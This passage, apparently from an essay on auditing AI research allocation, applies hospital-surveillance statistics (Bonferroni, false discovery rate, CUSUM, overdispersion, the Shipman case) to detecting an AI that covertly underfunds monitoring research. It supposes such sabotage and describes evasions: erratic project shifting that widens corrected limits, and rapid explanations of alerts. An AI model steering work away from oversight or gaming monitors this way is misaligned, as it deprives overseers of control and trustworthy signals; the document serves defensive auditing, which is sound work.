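|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 31% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% | 9% | 53% |
| 50% | 1% | 5% | 34% | 85% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 33% | 83% | 98% |

When steering is rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more steering. At a base rate of 1%, if an audit caught every steered case but kept the 5% false-positive rate, only 17% of the cases it flagged would actually be steered.

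A clean result is also weak evidence against steering. If an audit detects 50% of steering cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the chance that an unflagged case involves steering falls only from 1% to about 0.5%.

Nobody knows the real base rate of steering. If no current system steers its research, every flag is false, however good the audit is. In a similar case, Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, and every flag they checked was a false alarm. An auditor can avoid committing to one base rate by reporting a flag's likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. This ratio is 1.6 for the first row of the table and 10 for the second. Readers can multiply their own starting odds by it to get the odds after a flag.

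### Fifty branches, four times a year

An auditor who tests 50 branches every quarter runs 200 tests a year. If the AI is innocent and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about ten of them will raise a false alarm. If the branches vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given quarter is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a quarter (the familywise error rate) at or below 5%, the auditor flags a branch only if its p-value is below 0.05/50, or 0.001. The p-value is the chance that random variation alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The 5% limit holds even if the branches are related.

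However, the auditor misses more cases, because the z-score needed for a flag rises from 1.96 to 3.29. An auditor who would have caught a given cut 80% of the time now catches it only 31% of the time. In the earlier example of a 12% branch and a typical forecast error of 3 points, the smallest reliably detectable cut would grow from about 9 points to 13, which is more than the whole branch.

Auditors can divide the error budget unequally. If monitoring gets 2 percentage points of the 5% and the other 49 branches share the remaining 3, the chance of catching the same cut in monitoring is about 68%. Auditors must set the division before seeing the allocation, because otherwise they could always give the biggest share to whichever branch looked worst.

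Error budgets can also cover missed cases. The audit in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) set an upper limit in advance on how many new kinds of misbehaviour a model might show, and divided a 5% error budget among them. It aimed to keep the chance of missing any sufficiently common kind at or below 5%.

A less strict approach tolerates some false alarms as long as most alarms are real. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes software for finding unusual cases in large datasets, presents this as a way to manage limited resources, because investigators need to know what fraction of their alerts will prove false. The expected fraction is called the false discovery rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls it in three steps:

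1. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Each p-value gets a limit equal to its rank times the tolerated share of false alarms, divided by the number of tests. With 50 branches and a tolerated share of 10%, the limits are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and so on.
3. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and flags that branch and every branch with a smaller one.

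Here is how the rules would treat the five smallest p-values in one quarter, if those of the other 45 branches were all above 0.1:

| p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | No correction (5%) | Bonferroni (5%) | Benjamini-Hochberg (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.002 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 0.003 | 0.004 | Flag | – | Flag |
| 0.005 | 0.006 | Flag | – | Flag |
| 0.012 | 0.008 | Flag | – | – |
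| 0.020 | 0.010 | Flag | – | – |

The 10% is an average over many audits, so all three flags could still be false in a particular quarter. The usual guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or tend to move together. Allocation shares can violate this assumption because they must add up to 100%, so when one branch gains, others lose. A version valid under any dependence divides the limits by about 4.5 for 50 branches, and only the first flag in the table would remain.

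English hospital regulators faced this problem on a much larger scale. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe a system that could follow about 200,000 series of deaths at once. They thought it inappropriate to set a threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely, because they expected many of the hospitals' results to be truly unusual. Keeping false alarms below 10% of all alarms usually led to a threshold near p = 0.001. The regulators adopted that as a fixed rule, partly because a threshold that changes with the data is hard to justify to the public.

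These corrections deal only with chance, so an innocent skew will still be flagged once the portfolio is large enough. Under the false discovery rate, that flag would even count as a true discovery, since the branch really does depart from the forecast.

### One AI is one case

The base rate applies to AI systems, not branches. If one AI runs all 50 branches, either it has a goal that steers research or it doesn't, so an auditor who treats the branches as 50 independent cases will misjudge the evidence.

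Suppose 1% of AI systems steer, always by cutting only the monitoring branch. The test has a 5% false-positive rate in every branch and a 50% chance of detecting the cut. If the auditor accuses the AI whenever the test flags any branch, they will accuse 92% of innocent systems and 96% of steering ones. An accusation then raises the probability of steering from 1% to only 1.04%. If the auditor names monitoring in advance and ignores the other branches, a flag raises that probability to 9%.

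Several flags in the same quarter may also have a single cause. A model that tends to combine existing methods could depart from the forecast in 20 branches at once without having any hidden goal. The auditor would then learn only one fact about the model from all 20 flags.

This changes how false alarms are distributed across innocent systems, even if the average stays at ten a year. If branches were independent, most innocent systems would trigger roughly ten. In the extreme case where all the errors come from fixed habits shared across branches, 95% of innocent systems would never trigger an alarm, and the other 5% would trigger one in every branch every quarter. An organisation that owned one of these systems would see 200 false alarms a year and could easily mistake them for overwhelming evidence of steering.

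Auditing more organisations doesn't necessarily provide more independent cases. If 100 companies run copies of the same model, their portfolios may all tilt the same way for the same innocent reason. There may be only a few leading models at any time, so auditors cannot measure the base rate by counting guilty systems, as they could with thousands of doctors.

Evidence about the system carries over between branches. If investigators find that the AI wrote a plan to delay monitoring, they should become much more suspicious of the other 49 branches. If they trace the cut to a misworded instruction, they should check whether the same instruction affected the other branches.

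### The search for another Shipman

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Investigators caught him because he forged a will badly. The public inquiry that followed asked whether statistics could have exposed him sooner.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a running likelihood ratio, like the one for stalled projects, to deaths among Shipman's patients. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or only in 1997, depending on the data source and on whom they compared Shipman with. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, point out that the 1985 alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody then had data on individual doctors' death rates.

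A related method, the cumulative sum chart or CUSUM, keeps a running total of evidence that can never fall below zero. In the version that the hospital regulators used, each new z-score changes the total like this:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 2 × (z − 1))

Conventional thresholds are 3 for an alert and 5 for an alarm. For a portfolio, a positive z means that monitoring has received less than the forecast. If z is 1.5 every quarter, no single quarter reaches 1.96, but the total grows by 1 each quarter and reaches the alert threshold after three quarters and the alarm threshold after five. The floor at zero stops an AI from funding monitoring generously for two years and then using the accumulated credit to hide a cut.

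Because of the floor, an innocent branch will also cross the threshold eventually. If the z-scores are well calibrated, this takes at least 148 quarters on average at a threshold of 5. Fifty innocent branches would then produce at most about 1.4 false alarms a year, compared with ten from the simple 5% test. But if the forecaster overestimates monitoring work every quarter by enough to produce a z of 1.5 by itself, a harmless AI will also trigger the alarm after five quarters.

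In *Following Shipman*, Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003) tried CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. They chose a threshold designed for 97% successful detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, and allowed for multiple testing and for differences between patients that the data didn't record. Of the 33 doctors who crossed the threshold, only Shipman was a known murderer. Poor data and patients in nursing homes or hospices probably explained most of the other alarms.

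A stricter threshold reduced the list to 12 doctors, including Shipman. Spiegelhalter and Best report that the other 11 all had a substantial proportion of deaths in care homes, which probably explained their results. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, the signal alone would have shown only that Shipman was an outlier, not that he was a murderer. An investigation would then have failed to find an innocent reason.

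Five of the 11 GPs worked in West Sussex. Billett, Kendall and Old (2005) studied them in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, they found death rates 45% to 139% above the local average, and chance was an unlikely explanation for any of the five. The doctors with the highest rates also had the most deaths in nursing homes (a correlation of 0.95, though from only five doctors).

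Two experienced GPs then read the records of 153 patients for whom the five doctors had signed death certificates. In 114 cases, at least one of the two GPs would have signed too. In the other 39, the certified cause of death seldom matched the patient's history. This looked worrying at first but turned out to reflect missing information in those patients' notes, and the nursing homes may have held some of it. Billett and colleagues found no evidence of poor care and described the work as slow and expensive.

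An AI portfolio could mislead reviewers in the same way. A branch with poor logs would contain more unexplained endings than a well-documented one, and a reviewer might take them for sabotage. Research difficulty is like the nursing homes in that it affects the results and may be missing from the data. Investigators in West Sussex could count the patients who died in nursing homes, but no register lists how hard each research project was.

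### When everyone looks unusual

Statisticians found that death rates among patients of similar age varied more than 30-fold from doctor to doctor before adjusting for unmeasured differences between patients. This is overdispersion, meaning that results vary far more than chance would predict. An auditor who ignores it can find much of the population suspicious.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues give four reasons for overdispersion in hospital data, and all could apply to research. With enough cases, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Some measures reflect policy choices instead of chance, and research allocation is largely a policy choice. The adjustment for difficulty may be inadequate. Some institutions may really perform differently.

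One correction is to square all the z-scores, average them, and divide each z-score by the square root of that average. The average should be about 1 if chance is the only source of variation. In *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, a study of heart patients at 41 hospitals, it was 4.39. Dividing by the square root, about 2.1, would turn a z-score of 4 into 1.9. Several hospitals looked like outliers before the correction, but afterwards there was only one alert for poor performance.

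Another correction adds the unexplained variation between institutions to the sampling error, just as a portfolio auditor adds forecast error. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend it because it usually fits better. With either correction, they first replace the most extreme results, such as the top and bottom 10%, with the values at those cutoffs, so that the outliers they are looking for don't inflate the estimate of normal variation.

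Wider limits also hide real problems. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a study of Dutch intensive care units from 2013 to 2023, warns that systematic differences may remain among units that the usual charts treat as normal. An AI under audit could exploit the correction by shifting projects erratically among dozens of branches of its portfolio. Large gaps would then look ordinary, and the auditor might ignore the gap in monitoring. Pulling in the extreme results would not help much if most branches were erratic.

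The auditor could instead compare each branch with its own past, which controls for stable differences between branches. The baseline needs to cover several quarters, because a branch that had an unusually good quarter just before the audit began could otherwise appear to stall. English hospitals once received targets based on a single year's count of infections with the resistant bacterium MRSA. The Taunton and Somerset trust had 37 cases in one year and 23 in the next, which became its baseline. It had 40, 41 and 38 cases in the following three years, so it appeared to get much worse after what was probably one lucky year.

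### From a second look to suspension

Spiegelhalter and Best recommend treating alarms as a screening tool and following them with a cautious investigation in several stages. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a paper on outcomes in maternity care, likewise says that a signal shows a change in the rate but not its cause, and that every investigation should start by checking the data.

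The hospital regulators worked in stages. Between August 2007 and July 2008 they received 85 alerts about high death rates and, after internal checks, raised 42 of them with the hospitals. They first asked for information, which often explained the alert. Other alerts led to useful changes even when the original suspicion was wrong. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* describes a 2015 alert at Northern Devon Healthcare, after which an audit found no preventable deaths but did find that care could have been better and that the hospital had made errors in recording cases.

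A plausible explanation can also delay action. Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust, had been triggering alerts for several kinds of patient since mid-2007 and repeatedly blamed them on how it recorded data. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess mortality and many failures. An AI can produce explanations much faster than a hospital can, so an auditor should limit how many alerts the AI can explain away before somebody checks the work independently.

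For a portfolio, the auditor could begin by rechecking the records and how the software sorted projects into branches. If the gap remains, the auditor would next gather evidence that doesn't share the first test's weaknesses, such as re-runs of dropped projects or a cross-check by another AI. The organisation could then require a person to approve any cut to the branch and, only if the evidence became strong, suspend the AI from choosing research.

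Each step makes sense above a different probability of steering. Let C be the cost of taking the step if the AI is innocent, and B the loss it prevents if the AI is steering. The step is worth taking when the probability is above C / (C + B). The costs below are invented and measured in days of staff time:

| Response | Cost if the AI is innocent | Loss prevented if it is steering | Worth taking above |
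|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the records | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| Re-run dropped projects and cross-check | 40 | 460 | 8% |
| Require human approval for cuts to the branch | 300 | 1,000 | 23% |
| Suspend the AI from choosing research | 6,000 | 2,000 | 75% |

With the same base rate of 1% and a test with 50% detection and 5% false positives, one flag raises the probability of steering to 9%, which is enough to justify re-runs but not compulsory approval. A second flag from an equally good and fully independent test would raise it to 50%, and a third to 91%, which would justify suspension. The later flags would raise it by less if the tests shared a forecast or the checkers made the same mistakes.

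The auditor can find out how well the first test works by inspecting some branches that it didn't flag. Inspecting only the flagged branches would reveal the false alarms but not the misses. In 2006, English regulators inspected both hospitals that looked risky and a random sample of the others. In the risky group, 26% of the standards they checked were not being met, despite the hospitals' declarations of compliance, compared with 13% in the random group. The screening doubled the rate at which inspectors found failures, but it still missed many of them.

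The losses from a miss are the least certain figures in the table. If steering in the monitoring branch could contribute to a disaster equivalent to losing 600,000 days of work, suspension would be worthwhile at a 1% probability of steering, even before any test had raised a flag. An organisation that believed this should require approval for the AI's allocation of monitoring work from the start. That would lose far fewer days of work than suspending the AI and might prevent most of the same loss.

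False alarms also cause harms that are easy to overlook. Suspending an innocent AI stops all its work, including its monitoring research, so a false accusation can delay the technology the audit is meant to protect. It may also lead people to reverse a good decision they didn't understand. Staff who investigate ten false alarms a year may stop looking carefully before a real one arrives.
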